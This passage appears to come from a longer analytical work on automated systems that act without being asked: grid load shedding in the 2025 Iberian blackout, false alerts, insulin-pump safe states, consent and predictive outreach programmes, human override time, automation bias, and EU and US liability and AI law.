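Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts and generation falls to 9,500. Disconnecting 500 megawatts of customers brings the two back into balance. But if the voltage is already dangerously high, disconnecting those customers lightens the load on the lines and raises the voltage further. If the higher voltage trips another 800 megawatts of generation, demand is 9,500 and generation is 8,700, so the shortage has grown from 500 megawatts to 800. The relays then disconnect more customers.

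Local solar power can make load shedding even less effective. If a district uses 10 megawatts and its rooftop solar panels produce 6, disconnecting it relieves the main grid of only 4. On the day of the blackout, many small solar units were also disconnecting automatically because of the high voltage, and local network operators could not see the units' output in real time.

According to Albustami and Taha's account of the final report, load shedding worked correctly on the transmission grid, but overvoltage was widespread before and during it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had concluded soon after the blackout that its relays worked correctly. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it also acknowledged that it did not have enough information to assess load shedding on local networks. ENTSO-E attributes the failure to the overvoltage, which load shedding was not designed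 to stop. Blaming the blackout on load shedding would go too far, because generators were disconnecting in large numbers before the frequency fell.

### Were the disconnections correct?

During the blackout, the frequency relays on the transmission grid responded correctly to local conditions, and the operators who damped the oscillations acted correctly by the rules of the time. But Digital Substation reports that at least ten generator disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly because of a high voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid, although they should have stayed connected through a brief disturbance.

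Even full compliance might not have been enough. Meyer-Tien reports that generators were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, and Spain's grid could at times run at up to 435. At that limit, the margin was 5 kilovolts for some plants and none for others. In Portugal the upper limit was 420. Letting a plant disconnect at 435 is sensible for the plant, and the grid can normally manage without one. But when many plants have similar limits, a voltage that disconnects one is likely to disconnect others within seconds.

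Cause and effect can be hard to establish at this speed, even in a long investigation. Modern Power Systems, describing the panel's first report in October 2025, reports a reading of 435.4 kilovolts at the time of one early disconnection. The panel warned that the loss of generation might already have affected this figure because of how the instruments calculate and time their readings. At that stage, the reasons for two of the disconnections were unknown.

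The official minimum duration for recording a disturbance was also too long for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. According to an excerpt from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post, voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The European rules for classifying incidents count high voltage only after 30 seconds, so Spain had a total blackout without a recorded overvoltage violation. These rules only classify events afterwards, but an alarm with the same 30-second delay would have been useless.

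The panel found that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the rise in voltage. UKERC points out that renewable plants can do this, but Spanish rules did not require it. The grid operator had identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage also appear to have done so poorly. UKERC rejects the popular explanation that there was simply too much renewable energy, and the panel found that much higher inertia (more heavy spinning machinery on the grid) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

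The blackout is a weak argument for less automation in general, because Spain had too little automatic voltage control, though it had plenty of automatic disconnection. The panel wants better protection settings, more voltage control from generators, and defence plans that account for fast voltage changes.

Albustami and Taha propose software that would give an earlier warning. For each event that might come next, such as the loss of a plant or the switching of a reactor, it calculates whether the voltage at any relay would exceed its limit before the available controls could respond. If so, it looks for a fast adjustment of reactive power that would prevent the disconnection. It uses equations of the network rather than machine learning. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' response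 time. No operator has tested it on a real grid. It would need relay settings and voltages from inside plants, which operators often do not have. When data are missing, it can set bounds on them or report that it cannot reach a conclusion.

### False earthquake alerts and crash calls

On 4 December 2025, the earthquake warning system ShakeAlert warned people in parts of Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City. No such earthquake had occurred, and the US Geological Survey, which runs the system, withdrew the alert. ShakeAlert detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake that has already begun and estimates where strong shaking will follow, which gives people a few seconds to take cover.

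Most people who receive a false alert lose a minute and get a fright, and Mackie's findings suggest that one mistake, once explained, does little lasting damage. Some railways also respond automatically, including BART in the San Francisco Bay Area, which uses the alerts to slow its trains. If a derailment does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless delay and slowing prevents half of derailments, then by the threshold formula, slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a derailment is above 1 in 5,000. A railway can therefore accept many false alarms, as long as its signals keep the next train at a safe distance.

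False crash calls place more of the burden on other people. Apple introduced crash detection on its phones and watches in 2022, and that winter emergency dispatchers in American ski areas reported a wave of automatic calls from skiers who were unhurt. The devices had mistaken falls and abrupt stops for car crashes. Before calling, the device sounds an alarm and gives its owner a short time to cancel, which puts it at level 6 on the ten-level scale. A skier wearing a helmet, with the phone deep in a jacket, may not notice the alarm. The dispatcher then has to find out whether anyone is hurt, and other callers may have to wait.

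Apple's crash detection calls for help if the owner does not cancel during a countdown, but an owner who does not cancel may be unconscious or may not have heard the alarm. A longer countdown would reduce false calls but delay some real ones. Apple later adjusted the software. A fair test of such changes would count both the false calls and the real crashes that the device missed, but dispatch records can supply only the number of false calls.

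### When stopping is safe

A machine's *safe state* is the condition it enters when it detects a fault or can no longer rely on its data. For a train, this is usually a standstill. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the kind of crash described in the chapter on false braking. Disconnecting from the grid makes a generator safe, but may endanger the grid if many generators do it.

An insulin pump's safe state depends on time. Let p be the probability that a blockage alarm is right, F the harm from continuing to pump if the tube is really blocked, h the harm from each hour without insulin if it is clear, and t the number of hours the pump stays off. Stopping is better on average when

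pF > (1 − p)ht

Suppose F is 8 and h is 1. If 20 per cent of alarms are right, stopping insulin is worthwhile for up to 2 hours. If only 5 per cent are right, the limit is about 25 minutes. The same alarm can therefore justify a short pause but not leaving the insulin off all night. Long stops are even harder to justify if, as is probable, each further hour without insulin does more harm than the last.

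The pump could therefore check whether the blockage is real. After a short pause, it might try a very small dose and measure whether the tube was still blocked, while continuing to alert the wearer. Restarting could also be dangerous, because if the pump wrongly registered the tube as clear, the wearer might believe that insulin was getting through. Manufacturers would need to test this on real and false blockages, including with wearers who are asleep.

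Other machines can fall back on a simpler form of control. Tandem's customers, for example, turned off Control-IQ+ and kept receiving insulin at the programmed rate. This works only if the simpler system does not depend on the part that failed. A pump that has lost its glucose sensor can still follow a programmed rate, but one with a blocked tube cannot deliver insulin, so its wearer needs a syringe or pen and, if asleep, has to wake up in time to use it.

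## What people have agreed to and what they say when asked

An insulin pump delivers doses without its wearer approving each one, and a car makes an emergency stop without its driver's approval. If this is acceptable, the justification must be something other than consent given at the time.

### Five grounds for acting without asking

*Advance consent* works well for an insulin pump with predictive suspension. An adult who switches the function on has usually had it explained, sees its effects every day and can switch it off. But consent covers only what the person understood. Colorado customers who let a utility adjust their thermostats without knowing it could also lock them had not meaningfully agreed to a lockout.

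The *emergency exception* allows a doctor to treat a patient without consent when the patient cannot answer and there is no time to wait or to find someone who can answer for them. It does not apply if the doctor knows that the patient has refused. Many patients with a sepsis warning are not covered, because they are awake and the warning comes hours ahead. Earlier warnings are one of the benefits of prediction, but they make the exception harder to use.

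*Presumed consent* means acting on the belief that a person would agree, although they have not said so. A county employee who phones a stranger to offer help with the rent presumes that the stranger will welcome the call. This presumption is plausible for the call, but less plausible for the search through medical and arrest records that led to it.

An *opt-out default* enrols everyone and lets them leave, as when a utility moves households to a new tariff unless they object. Unlike presumed consent, it gives people notice and a way to refuse. It counts as consent only to the extent that people read the notice.

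Under a *condition of service*, people must accept the action or go without the service. German households that install a large heat pump or car charger have to let the network operator reduce the device's power. Their acceptance is weak evidence that they approve, since the alternative is to do without the device. The rule needs a justification other than their acceptance, such as preventing an overload that would cut off the whole street.

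### What kind of need a system infers

In 1972 Jonathan Bradshaw, a British social policy researcher, distinguished four types of need:

- *Normative need*: a person falls short of a standard set by experts.
- *Felt need*: a person wants something, whether or not they say so.
- *Expressed need*: a person has acted on a felt need, usually by asking for help.
- *Comparative need*: a person lacks a service that others with similar characteristics receive.

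In Bradshaw's terms, a declared need is an expressed need, while an inferred need usually combines comparative and normative need. For example, a homelessness model shows that a woman's records resemble those of people who later lost their homes. This is close to comparative need, although Bradshaw compared people by the services they received rather than by what later happened to them. Officials then set a norm by deciding how high a risk justifies a phone call.

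Neither step establishes a felt need. The woman may be frightened about her rent and too ashamed to ask for help, or she may have a sister with a spare room and not want to hear from the county. Her records could be the same either way, so the county would have to ask her to find out.

A system can still judge what a person needs more accurately than the person can by feel. For example, a glucose sensor can detect low blood sugar that its wearer cannot feel.

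### "They would have agreed"

People often defend unrequested action by saying that the person would have agreed to it. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The person is likely enough to suffer harm unless someone acts.
2. The action would reduce that risk at a cost the person would accept.
3. The person would agree if someone explained the facts and gave them time to think.
4. Nobody can ask them in time.
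5. When nobody can ask, it is permissible to do what the person would have agreed to.

It follows that the system may act. One objection is that the inference may be wrong. The argument can survive some false alarms, since a pump wearer might accept ten needless suspensions to avoid one dangerous low. But that number differs from person to person. The third premise is about an individual, while the evidence for it normally comes from a group. If 90 per cent of 10,000 people would welcome a call, calling them all means making 1,000 unwelcome calls.

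Preferences also change. Someone who accepts thermostat control in spring may not want it during a heatwave with a sick child at home. The action can also change what people want, so their gratitude afterwards does not prove that they would have agreed beforehand. Asking people afterwards is a reasonable way to decide whether to continue a reversible action, but it is too late to help someone who regrets an irreversible one.

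The premises also leave out the inference. A man might be glad of rent money and still object to an official combining his psychiatric and arrest records to work out that he needed it. If his flatmate opens the letter offering help, the flatmate learns of the prediction too. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the person would have agreed to the inference and to who would learn of it.

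Presuming agreement is easier to defend when people who disagree can have their refusal recorded, but refusal is sometimes impossible. A householder cannot opt out of load shedding, for example, because the relay disconnects the whole district. It makes more sense to defend load shedding as protection for everyone on the grid than to claim that each household would have agreed.

For slower systems, the fourth premise is often false. If a model predicts homelessness months ahead, the county has time to ask people whether they want help. It could also ask them, when they first use a service, whether they would accept such calls. The argument then supports contacting people to ask, but not doing anything more until they answer.

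Some legal scholars raise a different worry, which applies even to accurate predictions. They distinguish a lawyer's forecast, which helps a client choose what to do, from a *pre-emptive* prediction, which a government or company uses to restrict what other people can do. No-fly lists are one example. A person on such a list may not know what the prediction was based on and has little chance to dispute it, and the authorities no longer need evidence that the person has done anything wrong. These scholars connect the problem to the presumption of innocence and argue that people should be able to examine and contest predictions about them. An offer of rent money is not pre-emptive in this sense, because it gives people more options, but it would be pre-emptive for a landlord to use the same risk score to reject tenants.

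### Teenagers whose pumps stopped asking

Interviews suggest that many users are glad when a system works without their input. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* reports on interviews with 12 of the 24 teenagers who had spent eight weeks using a system that needs no meal announcements. All 12 said that managing their diabetes took less effort and they worried less about their glucose. One told his friends that he was "not really diabetic at the moment". Two were pleased that they no longer had to take out a phone or pump in front of other people.

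Some participants took up to two weeks to trust the insulin-dosing system, while others trusted it immediately. Three complained that it was too slow to bring down high glucose. A couple were happy to let it handle dosing but were frustrated that they could not switch off the alarm for urgent lows. Some ate less healthily because they relied on the system to handle the effect on their glucose. After the trial, several forgot to give themselves insulin at meals and needed days or weeks to readjust to managing without the system.

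Participants were less enthusiastic in the questionnaires than in the interviews. Of those who answered, 82 per cent were happy to have their glucose controlled automatically and 95 per cent would recommend the system. But their scores for diabetes distress and fear of low glucose were not significantly better than with their usual pumps, and they rated the system 70 out of 100 on average after using it, compared with expectations of 81 beforehand. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement in distress.

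The interviewer had helped care for two of the 12 interviewees, and parents could sit in, which may have discouraged criticism. For those under 16, a parent or guardian gave formal consent and the teenager gave written *assent*, meaning their own agreement. Assent matters especially for a device worn all day, because a parent might want the automation more than the child does.

### Implants that predict seizures

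Being warned of a danger can be harder to live with than having a machine deal with it. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 people in the first trial of a brain implant that predicts epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld device displayed the risk of a seizure. The patient could then take medication or move somewhere safe. The implant only gave advice, so it was not an anticipatory intervention, but its users lived with constant predictions about themselves.

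Four of the six felt more confident or in control. One ignored the device. Another, who had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, found the device "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control and became depressed again. At the other extreme, a woman said the device had become part of her and that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues suggest she may have had a distorted sense of what she could do. That could be dangerous if she relied on the device to judge when it was safe to take a bath and it missed a seizure.

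Gilbert (2015) had already asked in *A Threat to Autonomy?* whether such implants threaten patients' autonomy. Sarajlic's *Do Predictive Brain Implants Threaten Patient’s Autonomy or Authenticity?* discusses the same question for implants that could also give treatment automatically. The interviews suggest that the answer depends partly on the patient. A warning gives more choices to someone who wants to plan around seizures, but someone who copes by not thinking about them may lose that way of coping. Gilbert and colleagues recommend assessing patients' self-image before surgery and preparing them for possible changes. They also think it is acceptable for researchers to exclude people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image, at least while the implants are experimental and exclusion denies nobody an established treatment.

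Medical Xpress (2021) describes a study of 12 people with a different epilepsy implant, which automatically stimulates the brain to prevent seizures. Over two years, neither the patients nor their families noticed any change in personality or sense of self. An implant that acts without alerting the patient may be less disturbing than one that keeps reporting a risk, but the two studies involved few people and different devices.

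### The Sacramento tariff experiment

An experiment in Sacramento, California, measured how many of the people who accept an opt-out default actively agree to it. The experiment tested electricity prices and did not involve automatic control of anyone's equipment. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) describes how the city's utility randomly assigned households to groups. Some households could choose to join a new tariff. Others received a notice that they would be moved to it unless they objected by phone, post or online. A control group stayed on the standard tariff.

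One of the new tariffs charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the normal price, between 4 and 7 pm on 12 days each summer. The rest of the time it charged slightly less than normal. The utility announced each of the 12 days at least a day ahead. The reductions in the table are for the 75-cent hours.

| | Invited to join | Moved unless they objected |
|---|---|---|
| On the tariff at the start | About 20% | 96% |
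| Average reduction per household on the tariff | 0.66 kilowatts | 0.32 kilowatts |
| Average reduction per household approached | 0.13 kilowatts | 0.30 kilowatts |

Enrolling households by default produced more than twice the total reduction that inviting them did, although the average enrolled household cut its use by less. Of every 96 households on the tariff by default, about 76 (four-fifths) accepted it only passively and would not have joined if they had simply been invited. Fowlie and colleagues call these households "complacents". They still cut their use by about 10 per cent in the expensive hours, compared with more than 25 per cent for households that chose the tariff.

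The complacents do not seem to have worked out that the tariff suited them. Households that would have saved money without changing their habits were no more likely to stay than those that would have lost money. The complacents had also used the utility's online accounts less before the experiment, which suggests they were paying less attention to their electricity. More of the households enrolled by default dropped out when the utility sent a reminder before the second summer, so the first notice may not have been enough for some of them.

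Few people seemed to mind, though. In a survey afterwards, almost 90 per cent of respondents on the new tariffs were satisfied, compared with 80 per cent on the standard one. Fewer than 7 per cent of those on the new tariffs disagreed that they wanted to stay on them. But only 26 per cent of the default group replied, and only about 60 per cent of those respondents understood the prices they were paying, compared with 85 per cent of respondents who had chosen the tariff. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that people had not paid attention to the original choice but came to understand and like the tariff.

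This defence of the default is reasonable when the stakes are low. Households that stood to lose from the tariff would have lost about $15 on average over a summer if they changed nothing, they could leave at any time, and the utility had excluded customers in its medical assistance programmes from the experiment. The defence would be much weaker if the default let the utility lock thermostats, because someone who missed the notice could be seriously harmed. Utilities can also recruit many households through active consent, since 42 per cent of those invited joined the Canadian utility's remote-control programme.

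### What people write about AI in health care

Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed what people wrote in 14 medical communities on Reddit between January 2020 and March 2026. Unlike interviews and surveys, these discussions were not shaped by questions that researchers chose. They used keywords and a trained classifier to find 6,514 discussions of security, privacy or trust in health AI, then used a language model to sort them by topic and checked samples by hand.

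Human oversight came up in 31.6 per cent of the discussions, safety in just under 30 per cent and personally identifiable information in only 1.7 per cent. Nayan and colleagues conclude that people are more concerned about oversight and safety than about traditional privacy risks. The difference is smaller than those figures suggest, because personally identifiable information is a single narrow label. The study's categories for collecting, using and retaining data add up to 35 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for trust, which includes oversight and safety. Much of that 35 per cent is about companies reusing patients' records to train models, which many patients would call a privacy issue.

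Some of the posts are about consent. One person declined to let software record their therapy sessions, and others wanted patients to have to opt in. Another asked whether patients know when a clinic is using AI. People also worried about inference, because data on someone's diet can reveal intimate details about their health.

The percentages are shares of discussions already selected for such concerns, so they don't show how many patients are worried. Reddit users are not typical of patients, and the researchers could not verify who was a patient and who was a doctor. Many of the posts are about note-taking software and chatbots, not systems that treat anyone. The study is useful for finding objections that a survey might not ask about, such as the fear that doctors will have to approve so many computer-generated decisions that approval becomes a formality.

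### Los Angeles County's calls to people at risk of homelessness

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit contacts people who have not asked for help, while most homelessness prevention programmes wait for people to apply. The California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California, built a model that estimates who is likely to become homeless in the next 18 months. LAist reports that the model uses county records of emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance and arrests. Case managers offer support and money to the people it identifies. Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?* (2024) explains that many people become homeless after leaving a friend's sofa, a drug treatment centre or jail. They have no landlord to evict them, so a programme limited to preventing evictions would miss them.

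The model was built on data from about 47,000 people receiving county services. Of those it rated high-risk, 24 per cent became homeless, compared with 7 per cent of the whole group (Los Angeles Times (2025)). About three-quarters of the people it flags would therefore keep their homes without the programme.

The number of households a programme must help to prevent one case of homelessness depends on their level of risk. According to KPBS's *A new homelessness strategy is sweeping California* (2026), 0.9 per cent of people who received aid from a programme in Santa Clara County became homeless, compared with 4.1 per cent of similar people who didn't. That is a reduction of 78 per cent, but the programme still had to help about 31 households to keep one from becoming homeless. If aid in Los Angeles had the same proportional effect on people with a 24 per cent risk, the number would be five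 or six. At the Los Angeles programme's average payment of $6,469 (Los Angeles County, 2025), preventing one case would cost about $200,000 in payments at Santa Clara's level of risk and $35,000 at Los Angeles's. But many people in the Los Angeles programme have serious physical or mental illnesses, and money might help them less than it helps a family that has applied for help with one missed rent payment.

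Early results from Los Angeles are encouraging but weak. LAist quotes the director of the California Policy Lab as saying that 90 per cent of people complete the programme and are still housed. But about 76 per cent of the people flagged would be expected to keep their homes for 18 months anyway, so the programme's effect could be much smaller than that figure suggests. Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* reports that 335 participants in the pilot were 71 per cent less likely to enter a shelter than 1,285 eligible people who did not take part. The groups were not assigned at random, and people who answer a call from an unknown number, believe the offer and complete the enrolment may already have more stable lives than those the county couldn't reach.

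A randomised trial began in February 2023. The programme cannot help everyone who qualifies, so staff choose at random whom to contact (California Policy Lab, 2024). In the pilot, the county also randomised the amount of money. The National Association of Counties (NACo) reports that individuals received either $4,000 or $6,000, to test whether the extra $2,000 made enough difference. NACo said the trial's results would come in 2026, but the county now expects them in 2027.

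The trial will measure whether people keep their homes, but the county should also ask those who decline or don't answer what they thought of the call, because successful participants are a poor guide to whether people object to the use of their records. Someone who goes to an emergency room for medical care may not expect the visit to count towards a homelessness score. California Policy Lab's *New Report Offers In-Depth View of LA County’s Groundbreaking AI-Powered Homelessness Prevention* recommends using the outreach alongside services that people apply for themselves. Offering both also protects people in serious need who rarely use county services, since the model has few records to predict their need.

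### Suicide-risk outreach to veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced REACH VET in 2017. Every month, a statistical model uses health records to identify the 0.1 per cent of patients at each medical centre with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Patients can be identified even if they have never mentioned suicidal thoughts. A coordinator notifies these patients' clinicians, who review their care and are expected to contact them.

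Most flagged patients will not die by suicide, even if their relative risk is very high. If the usual rate is 35 deaths per 100,000 patients a year and the flagged group's rate is 30 times that, about 1 per cent of the group would die by suicide within a year. That risk is far too low to justify forced treatment, but it can justify a call from a doctor the patient already knows.

John McCarthy and colleagues evaluated REACH VET in 2021. They compared changes among flagged veterans with changes among those just below the cut-off, and with similar patients from before the programme. REACH VET was associated with more attended appointments, more safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. They found no clear effect on deaths. The study was not randomised, and suicide is rare enough that a worthwhile reduction would be hard to detect.

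In 2024, journalists criticised the model for giving weight to being white and male while leaving out military sexual trauma, which is much more common among women. The department said it would revise the model. This is a problem of comparative need, because two veterans in similar danger could receive different amounts of help if the model was trained mainly on men's deaths.

### Chatbot alerts to parents and the police

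Chatbot companies can also infer danger from what people write, but they usually have no doctor who knows the user. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of people reviews the case and can notify the parents. The company also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. A month earlier, it had said it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Some users objected to any human review of conversations they had thought were private.

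Both the parent and the teenager have to accept the link between their accounts. This is a form of advance consent, although a teenager may have little real choice if a parent insists. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent, which amounts to choosing a low threshold for action. A low threshold is easy to defend if a false alert leads only to an awkward conversation, but a teenager who had written about being gay or about violence at home could be in more danger once a parent started asking questions.

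OpenAI published no outcome data with the launch, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the alerts prevent self-harm. Researchers could test this by comparing self-harm among teenagers whose families were offered the alerts at different, randomly chosen times. They could separately ask teenagers whether they still felt able to seek help. Counting alerts that led to a family conversation would not be enough, because teenagers who expect a report may stop telling the chatbot how they feel. The software would then record fewer signs of danger even if just as many teenagers were at risk.

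## Who decides, who can stop it and who is liable

A person can veto an automated action only if there is time to notice it, understand it and respond. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), a review of research on drivers, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to start braking when they expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds when surprised. At 62 miles an hour, a car has to brake about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. If a surprised driver had to approve the braking first, the car would have to alert the driver at least 3.2 seconds before the predicted collision, when more of its predictions would be false alarms.

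| System | Time available | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Power line with a fast-trip setting | A tenth of a second | Nothing |
| Emergency braking | One or two seconds | Steer or accelerate to override it |
| Insulin pump | About 30 minutes | If awake, check with a finger-prick test, eat, or take manual control |
| Sepsis warning | Hours | Examine the patient, order tests, choose a treatment |

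The wearer of an insulin pump usually has enough time to check a single decision, but the pump makes a new one every five minutes, or 288 a day, including while the wearer is asleep. Only the sepsis warning gives a doctor enough time to consider each case properly.

Before the fastest systems run, engineers have to limit how much each system may do, choose its threshold and decide which customers a relay disconnects first. Afterwards, they need a log of what the sensors measured, what the software predicted, what it did and which version was running. The log's time resolution must be finer than the events it records. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had trouble with records that were too coarse. Reviewing logs is useful only if the reviewers can get the threshold changed.

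### Automation bias and misplaced blame

Even with enough time, people tend to accept a computer's suggestion when they should question it, which is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. This was a small laboratory study with no patients at risk, but it suggests that a doctor's approval may add little protection if the doctor sees the computer's answer first.

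In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

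A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits this description in part. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to American crash investigators, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving, and relied on a test driver to intervene. The driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

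However, watching the road was the driver's job, so there was some reason to blame her. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Elish's argument rests on selected cases, and an experiment gives it only partial support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes. When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants blamed whichever had made it. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Companies are sometimes held liable too. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

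A fair test of a person's liability is whether they had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. A sleeping pump wearer had none of these, while a doctor who approved a drug without opening the patient's record may have had all three. Authority depends partly on employers. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) points out that many employees will reject a computer's recommendation only if their organisation supports them in doing so. It also mentions encouraging staff to decide for themselves before looking at the computer's recommendation.

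### Permissions that depend on reversibility

Tang and colleagues give a software assistant four options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. It can move from acting to assisting or asking when its confidence is low or the risk is high. They also treat authorisation as a fixed limit, which no expected benefit can outweigh. An action must be one the user has authorised, and it must also satisfy

Pr(L > H) ≤ ε

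where L is the loss the action might cause, H is the level at which a loss becomes unacceptable, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Suppose a pump calculates that an extra dose would do good on average but has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a severe low. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the pump must not give that dose, however large the average benefit. The threshold formula used earlier, p > C/(eL), would allow a large enough benefit to justify it.

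Tang and colleagues propose separate permissions for reading data, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. The tiers are meant for software agents but also suit an insulin pump. The wearer could separately authorise the pump to read glucose, suggest a dose, pause insulin, message a relative and deliver insulin. Pausing insulin is easier to reverse than delivering it, but a longer pause is harder to undo, so permission to pause for 30 minutes should not automatically extend to eight hours.

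A strict rule against acting without verified permission would prevent a system from acting in an emergency when the person affected is unconscious or nobody can answer a request. Designers would have to include an emergency permission in advance, with narrow conditions for its use, and the law would have to allow it.

### Overrides that end by themselves

Herrmann reports that a truck's automatic braking system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off where this happens and occasionally forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that pauses the system for a preset time, after which it restarts and notifies the driver. An emergency stop, by contrast, can require a slow and costly restart, so people may avoid it and find workarounds.

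He calls the ability to make such temporary changes *intervenability*, and ranks six kinds by the mental effort they require:

1. Pause the system or reject one of its decisions.
2. Take over in detail, or change one decision.
3. Temporarily change its data, thresholds or rules.
4. Make such a change as an experiment and observe the result.
5. Change how it will act during a future period.
6. Change several connected systems and allow for side effects.

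A driver has time only for a simple override once the car is braking. Changing a threshold takes planning, so the driver has to do it before the journey. An insulin user can do more, such as setting a higher glucose target for the two hours around a football match.

Temporary overrides can also end too soon. If the match goes to extra time, the pump may return to its normal target while the player is still running. Herrmann wants the interface to make clear when an intervention starts and ends and who is in control. A pump could also prompt the user to extend the override shortly before it ends. Herrmann recommends recording every override and the reason for it. If drivers pause the automatic braking at the same slip road every day, the manufacturer may need to change the settings there, perhaps by replacing the braking with a clear warning. It should first check that the braking is not also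 preventing crashes there.

Herrmann derived the six levels from theory and did not test them. He notes that complete interfaces of this kind do not yet exist and that rare, unpredictable problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A manufacturer could still test the truck button by giving it to a random half of drivers and measuring how long the brakes stayed off.

An override also needs a safe fallback, such as a pump's programmed insulin rate.

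### European law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

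A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human has the final say. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling was about credit, but the same reasoning might apply to a hospital score that staff almost always follow.

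Article 22 of the GDPR gives people little protection from the fastest automated systems. A driver can contest automatic braking only after it has happened, and the GDPR does not apply to a relay that responds to grid frequency, because the relay uses no personal data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (relying too much on its output), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so where a person could not react in time, people could control the system through its settings and review its actions later. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

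For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. According to the Act's introductory text, such a component protects the infrastructure or people but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned model that shuts off power lines to prevent fires would probably qualify, but one that only forecasts demand for electricity trading probably would not. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It therefore excludes an ordinary frequency relay and probably also a pump that predicts by extending a line through recent readings, although medical device law still applies to the pump.

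Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as electricity supply and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The new Product Liability Directive applies earlier, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. Older products stay under the previous rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, whether or not it uses AI. A manufacturer can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

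The directive makes some claims easier to prove. If the injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

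### American rules for pumps and medical software

The FDA has separate rules for the pump, glucose sensor and dosing software in a closed loop, so a user can combine compatible devices from different companies. Under the rule for compatible pumps, the pump must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the dosing software, for example by returning to a programmed rate. It must also record insulin deliveries, commands, faults, lost connections, alarms and the user's responses to those alarms. The law therefore requires part of the fallback and logging described above.

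Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. This exemption does not cover software that advises patients or software that analyses a signal from a medical device, such as the pressure wave used by the Hypotension Prediction Index.

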